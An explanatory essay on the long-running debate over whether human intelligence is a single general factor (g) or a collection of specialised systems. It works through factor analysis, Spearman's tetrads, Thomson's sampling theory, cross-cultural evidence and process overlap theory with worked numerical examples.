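# Is human intelligence one general ability or a collection of specialised systems?

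## What is the dispute about?

Human intelligence is the ability to reason, plan, solve problems, grasp complex ideas and learn from experience. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) takes this definition from the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, and most researchers accept some version of it. But psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether intelligence is one ability or many.

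The case for one general ability starts from the finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on other kinds, even very different ones. This suggests that people have a single general intelligence in differing amounts. But a stroke can take away someone's language and leave much of the rest of their mind working, which suggests to the other side that the mind has separate parts.

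The dispute involves two questions. The first is why people differ in ability, and the second is how a single mind works and what parts it has. Robbie Case describes the second as a modern form of the first. In his account, psychologists used to ask whether differences in ability come from one underlying factor or from several faculties, and after the rise of cognitive science they asked whether the mind is an all-purpose computer or a set of special-purpose devices. It is better to keep the two questions separate, because someone can believe without contradiction that differences in ability come from one factor and that the mind is made up of many specialised systems.

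They also call for different evidence. We can learn something about how minds work by watching one toddler learn to talk, but finding a correlation requires comparing many people. Arthur Jensen, for decades the best-known defender of general intelligence, pointed out that Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered laws of memory by experimenting on one person, whereas the general factor "could never have been discovered with N = 1" (quoted in Borsboom and Dolan, 2006, *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*).

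### Differences between people

A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two things rise and fall together. Height and weight correlate positively, since taller people are usually heavier. A correlation near zero means that knowing one thing doesn't help predict the other, and a negative correlation means that as one goes up, the other tends to go down. Cronbach (1957), in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, reports a correlation of −0.80 between American psychologists' ratings of the great experimenters in their field and their ratings of researchers who studied naturally occurring differences between people. The more highly psychologists rated the first group, the lower they tended to rate the second.

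If several hundred people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, memory for digits and the ability to rotate shapes mentally, their scores on the different tests will correlate positively. Psychologists call this the positive manifold, and Kovacs and Conway (2019) describe it as a robust finding, though the correlations are weaker among people of high ability.

A factor is a dimension that statisticians calculate to summarise a set of correlations. At a school sports day, the children who sprint fastest also tend to jump and throw further than most, so a single "athleticism" score, calculated from the separate events, would capture much of the difference in their results. The general factor, or *g*, is the single dimension that summarises the positive correlations among mental tests, known as the positive manifold. A test's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor. Below *g*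 there are narrower group factors, because some tests are more closely related than others. Vocabulary and reading comprehension, for instance, correlate more strongly with each other than either does with mental rotation.

Kovacs and Conway argue that the general factor is an explanation only in a statistical sense. If all the tests correlate positively, a general factor follows mathematically, so reporting that one has found *g* largely repeats that the tests correlate. Psychological *g* is the further claim that one real mental or biological capacity causes the general factor. That claim could be true, but it needs its own evidence.

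Researchers also divide intelligence into fluid and crystallised. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems that prior knowledge doesn't solve, such as working out the rules of an unfamiliar card game by watching a few rounds. Crystallised intelligence is acquired knowledge and skill, such as knowing what "frugal" means or how to do long division. Raymond Cattell, who drew the distinction, thought that people build crystallised intelligence by using their fluid intelligence to learn. Measures of fluid intelligence correlate so strongly with *g* that statisticians can barely tell the two apart, which is one reason many people picture general intelligence as skill with unfamiliar puzzles.

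This line of research goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared how finely 24 schoolchildren could tell apart pitches, brightnesses and weights with how clever three people judged them to be. All nine correlations were positive, averaging 0.38. He compared such a result to two men whose fortunes move together because both own shares in the same stock, and he left the nature of the common element to "a later and very different task". Psychologists later disagreed about it. Spearman came to favour a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson replied that a large number of small influences would produce the same correlations. *A Gaggle of Gs* (Tredoux, 2025) quotes him still defending this view in 1952. Louis Thurstone argued in the 1930s for seven separate abilities. The existence of the statistical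 factor is no longer much in doubt. According to Burkart and colleagues, John Carroll won wide acceptance for it in 1993 with an analysis of more than 460 sets of test data.

### The design of one mind

In the second tradition, a module is a mental system specialised for one kind of input or task; face recognition is a common candidate. Some authors use the word more strictly, for a specialised system that also cannot use what the rest of the mind knows. Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, illustrates the strict sense with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal. A viewer can measure the lines, know they match, and still see one as longer, so the part of the mind that judges length seems to have no access to the measurement.

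A module is domain-specific, meaning it works on only one kind of problem. For example, some animals that store food have an exceptional memory for places but are no cleverer in other ways. A domain-general ability works on many kinds of problems. Keeping a goal in mind despite interruptions is one example, since it helps with both cooking a meal and filling in a tax return.

To find out whether two abilities depend on separate parts, researchers look for a double dissociation, in which some people lose ability A but keep B, while others lose B but keep A. A car example shows why both patterns are needed. If a car will not start but its radio plays, both may still depend on the same weak battery, which has enough power for the radio but too little for the starter. If a second car starts at once but its radio is dead, a weak battery cannot explain both cars, so the starter and the radio must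 each have something of their own that can fail. They may still share other parts, including the battery. Similarly, two abilities that show a double dissociation in patients with brain damage may still have some parts in common.

The modern debate about modules began with the American philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) revived "faculty psychology", the view that the mind contains many fundamentally different kinds of mechanism. *Whirring Away*, a review of the book in the London Review of Books, illustrates two ways to divide the mind into faculties. One treats memory as a single faculty that serves every skill, so that remembering a number and remembering a dance step are the same process. The other, which Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, preferred, treats mental arithmetic and tap-dancing as entirely separate faculties. Fodor assigned perception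 and language to modules, and reasoning and belief to "central systems" that can draw on anything a person knows. Evolutionary psychologists later argued that much of reasoning is modular too. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, defend that view, using a looser definition in which a module need only be specialised for some function.

The two traditions have had little to do with each other. Cronbach complained in 1957 that experimenters treated differences between people as a nuisance and counted them as error, while the other camp studied little else. Half a century later, Penke, Borsboom and colleagues still described evolutionary psychologists as looking for what all humans share, and students of individual differences as looking for variation around it.

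### Why one answer does not settle the other

Suppose a magazine scores 500 models of car from 0 to 10 on their brakes, engine and seats. The scores will probably correlate, because more expensive cars are better in all three respects. A statistician who analyses the scores will find a general factor, which we can call quality, and all three scores will correlate with it. The factor is useful because a buyer who knows only that a car has excellent seats can guess that its brakes are decent. But a mechanic who inspects the car will find separate brakes, engine and seats, and no component that corresponds to quality. If she disconnects the brakes, the engine will still run.

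So a general factor can arise from separate parts without a general-purpose mechanism. The factor in this example has a common cause, the money that the maker spent, but money is not a part of the car. Something similar may be true of people. Scott Barry Kaufman, in Scientific American's *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?*, mentions harmful mutations as one possible cause of *g*, because they could make many separate mental mechanisms work a little worse at once.

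The magazine's scores could also have arisen in another way. Suppose one onboard computer ran the brakes, the engine and the seats, and some models had better computers than others. The scores would again correlate, but this time the cars would have a general-purpose part. We cannot distinguish the two cases from the scores alone. If every model had an identical computer, it would still run everything but would not contribute to the correlations, because something that does not vary cannot account for differences.

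Borsboom and Dolan make the same argument with birth weight, which may affect a person's health, athletic ability and chances of survival. If nobody could weigh babies, a statistician could still infer differences in birth weight from the correlations among its effects, using the same method that yields *g*. This would not show that people have a birth-weight organ. Borsboom and Dolan were replying to Satoshi Kanazawa, who had proposed in 2004 that *g* is an evolved mechanism for dealing with novel emergencies, such as a flash flood that cuts a man off from his band. They call his proposal a category mistake because *g* is a scale on which people have positions, not a mechanism inside each person.

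That seems right, but it shows only that we can't infer a mechanism from test scores. A general-purpose mechanism might still exist, and differences in how well it works might be what produce *g*. Burkart and colleagues think that *g* tracks a real general capacity in humans, and they cite evidence beyond the correlations themselves, such as its links with brain structure and with success at school and work. These links are suggestive but not decisive, because "quality" in the car example would also predict resale value.

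There is some direct evidence that the structure of cognitive performance within a person differs from the structure across people. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, compared how one person's scores on different tasks vary together from day to day with how scores vary together across people. The patterns did not match, and the general factor was much less prominent within people than between them. Day-to-day changes may reflect sleep and mood as much as the design of the mind, so the within-person pattern cannot be used to identify the mind's parts. However, the mismatch does show that a structure found across people cannot be assumed to hold within each person.

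Kaufman and three colleagues addressed both questions with the same participants. They used a version of the Wason selection task, a well-known logic puzzle. In the classic form, people see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and must decide which to turn over to test a rule, such as "every A has a 3 on its back". The right choice is the A and the card showing a 7, because an A behind the 7 would break the rule. Only 10 to 20 per cent of people choose correctly, but over 75 per cent solve one version with a realistic setting. Evolutionary psychologists attribute the gap to mental modules for detecting cheats and avoiding danger, though there are other explanations.

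Kaufman's team gave people 70 such problems. Some rules were arbitrary (diet soda must go in a purple container), some concerned safety (surfers in cold water must wear a wetsuit) and some concerned fair exchange. People found the safety and exchange rules far easier than the arbitrary ones, as the module theorists would expect. Yet people with higher *g* were more accurate on all three kinds. These results are compatible, because the first is about how people in general handle different material and the second is about differences between people.

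### The four possible positions

If the two questions are separate, there are four combinations of answers, and somebody has come near each of them.

| | A general-purpose mechanism | No single general-purpose mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| **A general factor** | Spearman, with his mental energy; Burkart and colleagues, who add modules | Thomson; Kovacs and Conway |
| **No general factor** | John Watson, roughly | Thurstone in the 1930s |

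Watson, the founder of behaviourism, is hard to place. Behaviourists explained all learning by the same few laws, which puts him on the left. His row is less clear. Cronbach reports that Watson thought experimenters could create and remove individual differences at will, and that these differences therefore had no scientific importance. This is closer to dismissing the general factor than to denying that it exists. Thurstone did deny it for a time, but later accepted that his separate abilities correlate. Fodor's central systems would also put him on the left, but his theory is about the design of the mind and does not determine a row.

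Because the positive manifold is so well established, few researchers now defend the positions in the bottom row of the table, and the main disagreement is between the two in the top row. The line between those two is less clear than the table suggests. Kovacs and Conway accept that people use several attention and control processes in tests of nearly every kind, but deny that these add up to one general ability. *Evolution of Domain-Generality* counts much the same processes, the executive functions of working memory, as the general mechanisms that intelligence tests capture. Part of the dispute is therefore about how unified a set of processes must be to count as general intelligence.

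Language became the test case because both traditions have a strong claim to it. Vocabulary tests are among the better measures of the general factor, and Barrett and Kurzban call language perhaps the prototypical example of a supposed module. Researchers can also check the question unusually directly by studying how much thinking survives in people with aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage.

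## How strong is the evidence for a general factor in test scores?

Spearman found only positive correlations among his measures of village children, and he found the same in a second group, boys at a preparatory school. He ranked the boys in Classics, French, English and mathematics by their examination results, adjusted for age, and also included their musical talent and how finely they could tell two notes apart. The correlations ranged from 0.83 between Classics and French to 0.40 between pitch discrimination and musical talent. Oddly, musical talent correlated more strongly with mathematics (0.51) than with pitch discrimination.

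The correlations also fell into an order, which Spearman called a hierarchy. Classics correlated more highly than French did with each of the other four measures, French more highly than English, and so on down the list, with two ties and one reversal. He concluded that one common function "saturated" all six measures to different degrees, which would produce such an order.

### How factor analysis works

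Suppose four tests have nothing in common except *g*, and their loadings on *g* are 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for mental rotation and 0.5 for memory for digits. The correlation between any two tests is then the product of their loadings. For example, people who score one standard deviation (the usual unit of distance from the average) above the mean in vocabulary will on average be 0.8 standard deviations above the mean on *g*, and so 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 standard deviations above the mean in arithmetic.

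| | Vocabulary (0.8) | Arithmetic (0.7) | Mental rotation (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Arithmetic (0.7)** | 0.56 | | |
| **Mental rotation (0.6)** | 0.48 | 0.42 | |
| **Digit memory (0.5)** | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

This table has Spearman's hierarchy. Vocabulary correlates best with everything because it has the highest loading, and digit memory correlates worst.

Researchers have to work in the other direction, from the correlations to the loadings. In this example, multiplying vocabulary's correlations with arithmetic and rotation (0.56 × 0.48) and dividing by the correlation between arithmetic and rotation (0.42) gives 0.64, the square of vocabulary's loading. Real correlations contain sampling error, so no set of loadings fits them exactly. Factor analysis therefore uses a computer to search for the loadings whose products come closest to the observed correlations. If subtracting those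 products leaves large correlations, the analyst adds another factor.

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance (the spread of its scores) that the factor accounts for. For the four tests the shares are 64, 49, 36 and 25 per cent, an average of 43.5 per cent. The remaining 56.5 per cent of the variance, on average, comes from abilities specific to each test and from measurement error.

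Spearman later devised a check, the tetrad, that anyone can make without knowing the loadings. Split the four tests into two pairs, multiply the two correlations, and do the same for the other two ways of pairing them:

- vocabulary–arithmetic × rotation–digits: 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168
- vocabulary–rotation × arithmetic–digits: 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168
- vocabulary–digits × arithmetic–rotation: 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

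The products are equal because each contains all four loadings once. If a reading test with the same loading of 0.7 replaces arithmetic, its correlation with vocabulary should again be 0.56. But both tests depend on knowing words, so the actual correlation might be 0.70. The top product would then rise to 0.21 while the others stayed at 0.168, and the analyst would know that something besides *g* links the two verbal tests.

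Spearman's figures do fairly well on this check. For Classics, French, mathematics and music, the three products are 0.42, 0.40 and 0.42. With pitch in place of mathematics, they are 0.33, 0.38 and 0.41, which agree less closely. But his main results came from only 22 boys. In a sample that small, an observed correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, so the neatness of the hierarchy is partly due to luck. His data are decent evidence that the measures correlate, but they only weakly support the claim that a single factor explains everything the measures share.

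Spearman claimed a much stronger result after correcting his correlations for measurement error. The reasoning is sound, and he demonstrated it with a shooting target. A man and a woman fired at the same series of numbered bands. Their hits correlated at only 0.52, because both often missed. The man's rounds correlated with each other at 0.74, and the woman's at 0.36. Dividing 0.52 by the square root of 0.74 × 0.36 gives about 1, which is correct because they had aimed at the same bands.

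When Spearman applied this correction to the village children, their average correlation rose from 0.38 to about 1. He concluded that general intelligence and general sensory discrimination are the same thing, but 24 children were too few to support that. The correction was also too large, since his formula gave 1.01 for the village and 1.04 for the preparatory school, and no true correlation can exceed 1. He averaged these figures with lower ones from a second formula and reported 1.00.

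### From one factor to a hierarchy

Spearman also found an exception to his rule. At the preparatory school, the element common to two Latin exercises correlated at only 0.86 with the element common to two French ones, so about a quarter of what each pair shared was specific to that language. He thought such exceptions arose only between very similar activities. As other psychologists collected larger sets of data, they found many more, and the tetrad check kept failing. Spearman eventually accepted group factors alongside *g*, though reluctantly.

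Thurstone went further in 1938 and tried to do without *g*. This was possible because many different sets of factors can describe the same table of correlations, just as a cartographer can lay a grid at any angle over the same towns. Spearman ran one axis through the middle of all the tests. Thurstone turned the axes until each ran through a cluster of similar tests, and interpreted the clusters as primary abilities, such as number, space and word fluency.

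Thurstone at first kept his axes at right angles, which treated the abilities as uncorrelated. This fits badly with a positive manifold. If verbal and spatial ability were unrelated, and vocabulary measured only verbal ability and mental rotation only spatial ability, the two tests would correlate at zero, but they correlate at 0.48. He later allowed the angles between the axes to be smaller, so that each axis could pass through its own cluster of tests. The primary abilities then correlated with one another. Correlated abilities can be factor-analysed just as correlated tests can, and doing this produced *g* again as a factor one level above the primary abilities.

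Cattell proposed two broad abilities, fluid and crystallised, and his student John Horn added others, including visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Horn refused to put anything above them and dismissed the general factor as a hodgepodge of distinct abilities. Carroll's 1993 analysis put the general factor, *g*, above the broad abilities. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, now the standard scheme among test makers, is a hierarchy with narrow abilities at the bottom, then broad ones, then *g*.

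In a hierarchy, a test's loading on *g* is its loading on a broad ability multiplied by that ability's loading on *g*. If mental rotation loads 0.75 on a broad spatial ability, which itself loads 0.8 on *g*, then mental rotation loads 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 on *g*, the same figure as before. So the general factor survived Thurstone's challenge, but it explains less than Spearman had thought, since lower-level factors account for many of the correlations between similar tests.

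### Different tests, different countries

If *g* were only a by-product of a particular set of tests, another set should give a different *g*. If the tests do measure a single general ability, two long and varied batteries should give nearly the same *g*, because the peculiarities of the separate tests partly cancel when the scores are added. In the four-test example, a person's total score correlates at 0.87 with *g*. Twelve tests of the same quality would raise that to 0.95, provided they still had nothing in common except *g*.

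In 2004, Wendy Johnson and her colleagues gave three batteries of tests to one group of people and found that the batteries' general factors correlated completely. *Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the comparison under less favourable conditions. The participants were 500 Dutch seamen of similar age and a somewhat narrow range of ability, and their five batteries emphasised perception and dexterity, with little verbal content. The general factors still correlated at 0.95 or more, except for the one from the Cattell Culture Fair Test, whose correlations with the others were weaker, at 0.77 in the lowest case. That test has just four tasks, all puzzles in which people complete a pattern of shapes.

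That exception shows that the agreement depends on each battery including varied tests. A battery made of one kind of puzzle yields a *g* that is partly skill at that kind of puzzle. Carroll accepted that the choice of tests affects the general factor. With a wide enough mix of tests this effect mostly disappears, which is the best reason I know of to think that *g* is more than an accident of test selection.

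Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations*, looked for a general factor where it seemed least likely to appear, using 97 existing samples of 52,340 people from countries that were neither Western nor industrialised. In 71 samples, the first analysis produced a single factor. In 23 of the other 26, it produced several factors, which correlated strongly enough for a second analysis to yield a single factor. Two samples did not allow this second analysis, and in one the result depended on the method of counting factors. On average, the first factor accounted for 45.9 per cent of the variance, about as much as in Western samples.

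The survey is impressive but less decisive than "94 out of 97" suggests. Positive correlations guarantee a general factor, so the informative finding is that the tests correlated, and about as strongly as in the West. Some data sets had only four tests, which makes a second factor hard to detect. Warne points out in notes on the annotation site Hypothesis (2019) that the strongest factor, with 86.3 per cent of the variance, came from four measures, three of which were written verbal tests. Half the samples had 170 people or fewer.

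Fradera (2018) noted in *New cross-cultural analysis suggests that "general intelligence" is a human universal* that a general factor found in every country need not be the same one. Johnson's team could correlate the factors directly because the seamen took all five batteries, but nobody in the survey took the tests of two countries. Warne and Burningham also warn that their results cannot support comparisons of ability between societies, which would require proof that the tests work the same way in each.

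Studies of single samples also support a general factor. Pluck and Cerone (2021, *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*) gave 11 tests to 217 adults in Ecuador. All 55 correlations between the tests were positive and large, and the scores yielded a single general factor.

### What the general factor leaves out

Estimates of *g*'s share of the variance in intelligence tests usually fall between 40 and 60 per cent, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. Some of that range comes from the choice of method. Principal components analysis, a common shortcut, counts some of the variance specific to each test as shared. It would attribute 57 per cent of the variance in the four-test table to its first component, whereas factor analysis gives 43.5 per cent.

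Around half of the variance in test scores is not due to *g*, the general factor, and not all of that half is error, so two people with the same *g* can differ a good deal in what they are good at. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* reports that *g* is among the best predictors of results at school and work, but that the rest of the variance in test scores also helps to predict them.

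The positive manifold is also less tidy than textbooks suggest. *g versus c* observes that published tables of correlations often contain low, zero and even negative values, and suggests that test makers might treat such items as "rotten apples" and remove them. If they do, the manifold is partly a product of how tests are built. The best reply comes from the non-Western survey. Several of its data sets came from researchers who doubt the importance of *g* and had good reason to include tests that would break the pattern. Their data still produced a general factor, with three ambiguous exceptions.

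The strength of the general factor can also change over time. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* compared Austrians tested in 2005, 2011 and 2018, and found that scores rose while the positive correlations between tests weakened. So the share of variance that *g* accounts for depends on the population and the tests used.

### Is vocabulary or puzzle-solving closer to *g*?

Vocabulary tests load highly on *g*. In one Scottish sample that took a version of the Wechsler adult scale, the most widely used family of intelligence tests, vocabulary had the highest loading of the 11 subtests (0.83), and a timed symbol-copying task had the lowest (0.48). Vocabulary's high loading is surprising if *g* is skill with unfamiliar problems, because knowing what "frugal" means takes no reasoning during the test.

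Kan, Wicherts and colleagues (2013), in *On the Nature and Nurture of Intelligence and Specific Cognitive Abilities*, found that the more a Wechsler subtest depended on culture, the more variance it shared with *g*. The correlation was 0.82 for the children's scale and 0.83 for the adult one. They measured cultural dependence by counting the items that test makers had to change when they adapted the scale for 13 countries. Test makers changed 35 per cent of the items for vocabulary, 22 per cent for general knowledge and 1 per cent for copying block patterns.

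The Wechsler scales contain many verbal subtests, which could bias the general factor towards verbal ability. But Kan and colleagues found the same tendency in data from 126 pairs of adult twins who had taken 42 tests from several batteries.

For broad abilities, however, the order is reversed. Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026), in *More than "just 1 g"?*, reanalysed a data set with 66 subtests from six batteries and 3,927 people aged 6 to 18. Fluid intelligence loaded 0.99 on *g*, so the two were practically identical, while crystallised intelligence loaded only 0.81. Yet the average crystallised test loaded slightly higher on *g* than the average fluid test. Both can be true because of the multiplication rule. The middle row below follows from the other two.

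| Loadings in the data of Sarraf and colleagues | Crystallised | Fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Broad ability on *g* | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Average test on its broad ability | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Average test on *g* | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Someone who knows many words usually knows many facts, so a score on one knowledge (crystallised) test is a good guide to scores on the rest. But part of what these tests share is knowledge rather than *g*. Reasoning (fluid) tests have less in common. More than half of the variance in a typical one is specific to that test, but what they share is almost entirely *g*. A vocabulary test is a better single measure of *g* than a reasoning test, but a varied set of reasoning tests is better than a set of knowledge tests. On these figures, the total of twelve fluid tests would correlate with *g* at about 0.94, compared with only 0.80 for twelve crystallised tests.

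This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't explain why recalling the meaning of a word should measure *g* as well as a hard puzzle does. According to Cattell's investment theory of learning, a large vocabulary is a record of past reasoning. Sarraf and colleagues object that the evidence for this is thin. They cite a 2004 study by Ferrer and McArdle that tracked fluid ability and knowledge as people grew up, and did not find that fluid ability contributed to knowledge. Pluck and Cerone suggest instead that the systems that store words and concepts are used in all kinds of thinking. Sarraf and colleagues reply that such systems should occupy well-defined places in the brain, whereas imaging studies link general knowledge to the quality of a widespread network.

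They propose two general factors. The first is a real capacity, made up of working memory, attention and reasoning, that causes people to do well or badly on fluid tests. No single puzzle can measure all of it, which is why fluid tests have modest loadings. The second summarises many influences on how well the whole brain takes in and keeps information, much as a cost-of-living index summarises prices without causing them. Knowledge tests measure this second factor well.

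The explanation of the modest fluid loadings is plausible and fits the table. The evidence for a second *g* is much weaker. Sarraf and colleagues show that twelve crystallised tests form a denser network of correlations than twelve fluid tests, with 97 per cent of the possible links compared with 55 per cent. They call this a stronger test of the puzzle, but tests that load 0.88 on a common factor are bound to correlate more strongly with each other than tests that load 0.67, so the denser network adds no evidence beyond the loadings.

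They also looked for genetic effects on test scores that bypass the ordinary general factor. In four large studies these direct effects were larger for crystallised tests, but by an average of only 0.04, and one of the four showed no difference. In the study they examined most closely, 14 of the 20 direct effects were positive, which they took as a sign of a second general factor. They put the probability of this happening by chance at 3.7 per cent, but that is the probability of getting exactly 14 heads in 20 coin tosses. The relevant probability, of getting 14 or more, is 5.8 per cent.

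## Does a general factor need a single cause?

The positive correlations between test scores need an explanation whether the scores contain one general factor or two. Psychologists have proposed four main ones. People may differ in one underlying capacity that affects every test. The tests may overlap in the many small mental elements they require. A few attention processes may limit performance on all the tests. Or abilities may start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps the others to grow.

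Of the four explanations, only the single capacity amounts to psychological *g*. The other three explain the same statistical factor, which researchers in this debate often call psychometric *g*, without a single capacity.

### One underlying capacity

In the single-cause view, a score is the person's *g* multiplied by the test's loading, plus an ability specific to that test. Scores on different tests would therefore be uncorrelated among people with the same *g*.

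So far this is only arithmetic. Psychological *g* adds the claim that changing a person's *g* would change her test scores. If so, with the loadings from the earlier four-test example, a pill that raised her *g* by one standard deviation would raise her vocabulary by 0.8 of a standard deviation and her memory for digits by 0.5. A table of correlations can't show whether this would happen, because it is calculated from people whose *g* nobody has changed.

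Spearman suggested that the cause was mental energy. According to *Scant evidence for Spearman’s law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, he compared it to the coal in a steam engine. Doubling the coal does not double the engine's speed, and extra mental energy might likewise do less for people who already have plenty. He tentatively offered this as a reason why *g* might matter less among able people.

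Nobody found a way to measure mental energy, and later candidates for a single cause were more concrete. They include the speed of information processing, working memory, brain size, and the efficiency and plasticity of neurons (plasticity is how readily they form new connections). *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* also lists the functioning of mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, which is close to a literal version of Spearman's idea.

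Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, accept that there is ample evidence that proposed causes of *g*, such as mental speed, play a major role in intelligence, but none has been generally accepted as the single cause. Mental speed can be measured by inspection time, the shortest glimpse a person needs to make a simple judgement, such as which of two lines is longer. If mental speed were *g*, inspection time should correlate more strongly with *g* than with any narrower factor. Jensen, who thought *g* had a biological basis, acknowledged in *jensen responses*, a reply to critics, that inspection time correlates with *g* but is more strongly associated with a narrower factor of perceptual speed.

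On the single-cause view, mental tests are like thermometers. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of measuring temperature in many places with a set of mediocre thermometers. The readings correlate because temperature causes them all, and factor analysis recovers the temperature. But factor analysis works equally well on the figures behind an economic index, which summarises those figures without causing them.

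### Many elements, sampled at random

Thomson thought *g* might be more like the index. In a passage that Tredoux quotes, he wrote that factors might have no more reality than "an index of the cost of living". His alternative, sampling theory, began with dice. If two totals include some of the same dice, they will correlate, even though each die falls independently. Thomson proposed that mental tests correlate for the same reason, because they draw on some of the same elements of the mind, which he called "bonds". He deliberately left open what bonds are. They could be inherited genes, pieces of information, practised skills or "little habits of thought".

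The mathematics is simple. Take 100 independent elements on which people vary equally, and let a person's score on a test be the sum of her levels on the elements that the test requires. Vocabulary requires 64 of them, picked at random, and arithmetic requires 49. On average, 49 per cent of vocabulary's 64 elements, or 31.36, will also belong to arithmetic. The correlation between two such sums is the number of shared elements divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

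31.36 / √(64 × 49) = 31.36 / 56 = 0.56

In general, two tests that require fractions *p* and *q* of *N* elements will share *pqN* of them on average, and their expected correlation is

*r* = *pqN* / √(*pN* × *qN*) = √(*pq*)

Fractions of 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.25 therefore reproduce every correlation in the four-test table, and Spearman's tetrads are equal too, though the model contains no general ability. The fractions are the squares of the loadings, but 0.64 is now the share of the mind's elements that the vocabulary test requires, not the share of variance in vocabulary scores that comes from *g*. Chance affects how many elements two tests share, but it has less effect on the correlation when there are more elements. With 100 elements, the correlation of 0.56 would typically be off by about 0.04, and with 10,000 by about 0.004.

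The result alarmed some of Spearman's supporters, including his pupil Cattell, who remembered feeling "something near panic". The statistician Cosma Shalizi updated the demonstration in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), using 2,766 independent abilities that together look like one *g* in a factor analysis.

Shalizi also had a computer generate a thousand tables of random positive correlations among five imaginary tests. On average, a single factor accounted for 47 per cent of the variance, about as much as *g* does in real data. This is weaker evidence against *g* than it seems, because five tests make a small battery, and with six the figure fell to 43 per cent. But the percentage reflects how strongly the tests correlate, whatever the cause. If every test in a battery correlates with every other at 0.45, for example, the general factor will account for exactly 45 per cent of the variance.

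Tredoux objects that Thomson put *g* back in without admitting it. He argues that if any element can contribute to any test, each element is a small piece of general ability, and all of them together are general intelligence "sliced and diced into pieces". He has a point, because each person's total across all 100 elements will correlate with vocabulary at √0.64 = 0.8, with arithmetic at 0.7, and so on, exactly as *g* does. Among people with the same total, the tests would no longer correlate. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) revived the theory, and in Bartholomew's version the total number of a person's bonds determines her mental capacity.

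But the total isn't a cause the way temperature is. Two people can have the same total while being strong in different elements, and a pill that raised the total evenly would have to act on all 100 elements at once. Thomson said he meant that the causes behind the factors were "an inextricable tangle", and he resented the suggestion that he was only calling *g* composite.

#### Three objections to sampling

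Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck rejected sampling theory on three grounds. If tests load highly on *g* because they require many elements, only complex tests should have high loadings, but some very narrow tests have them too. The theory predicts that similar tests share more elements than dissimilar ones and so correlate more strongly. Yet searching a display and searching one's memory, which seem unrelated, correlate highly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. The theory also predicts that brain damage impairs all abilities, but it sometimes impairs only one.

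Van der Maas and colleagues replied in 2017 that the facts behind these objections may not be robust. Even if the facts hold, the objections about narrow tests and mismatched pairs depend on being able to tell how many elements a test requires by looking at it. Repeating digits backwards, for example, means reordering a list while holding it in mind, and the reordering may require many elements that repeating the digits in order does not.

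This defence makes sampling theory hard to test. If the only way to count a test's elements is to look at its correlations, the theory can accommodate almost any set of positive correlations. Jensen complained that it was too vague to refute directly. But Van der Maas and colleagues point out that when he discussed whether *g* is a single process, he used arguments much like the sampling theory he had rejected.

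The objection from brain damage is the strongest of the three, but it refutes only completely random sampling. If vocabulary requires 64 per cent of all elements and arithmetic 49 per cent, and the elements are scattered randomly across the brain, a stroke that seriously harms one will harm the other. But if the elements for language sit close together, a stroke could destroy many of them and leave arithmetic mostly intact. Such clustering would also produce group factors, since two verbal tests would share more elements than they would by chance.

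Tredoux raises a different objection, about what makes a test hard. In Thomson's theory, a harder test uses more of the mind's elements. But the steps of a long calculation depend on one another, so applying more elements to all of them at once will not help, and something has to organise the work.

### A shared bottleneck

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory is a version of sampling in which the shared elements are executive processes, which supervise other mental work, for example by holding on to a goal, ignoring distractions, switching between tasks or replacing out-of-date information in memory. A word puzzle requires some executive and some verbal processes, while a mental rotation item requires some executive and some spatial ones. In this theory, no process takes part in every item, so there is no general ability, but tests of every kind draw on executive processes.

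Thomson's elements add up, so having more of one can make up for having less of another. In process overlap theory, this is true only within a domain. A strong spatial process can make up for a weak one, but spatial and executive ability cannot make up for each other. For example, someone who is very good at rotating shapes will still get an item wrong if they lose track of the question.

Kovacs and Conway express this in an item response model, a formula for the probability that a particular person answers a particular item correctly. With one executive and one specific ability it is

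*P* = 1/(1 + e^−(θ_g − b_g)) × 1/(1 + e^−(θ_s − b_s))

θ_g is the person's executive ability for the item and b_g is the item's executive difficulty, while θ_s and b_s are the same quantities for the specific ability, such as verbal skill. Each fraction is the probability that the person meets one of the item's two demands, executive or specific. It equals 0.5 when ability matches difficulty and approaches 1 as ability increases. Because the formula multiplies the fractions, a person has to meet both demands to solve the item. The full model can include more than two domains, and each ability consists of several processes.

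The table shows what this means for a verbal item with both difficulties set at 0.

| Chance of a correct answer | Average verbal ability (θ_s = 0) | Excellent verbal ability (θ_s = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak executive ability (θ_g = −2)** | 6% | 11% |
| **Strong executive ability (θ_g = 2)** | 44% | 84% |

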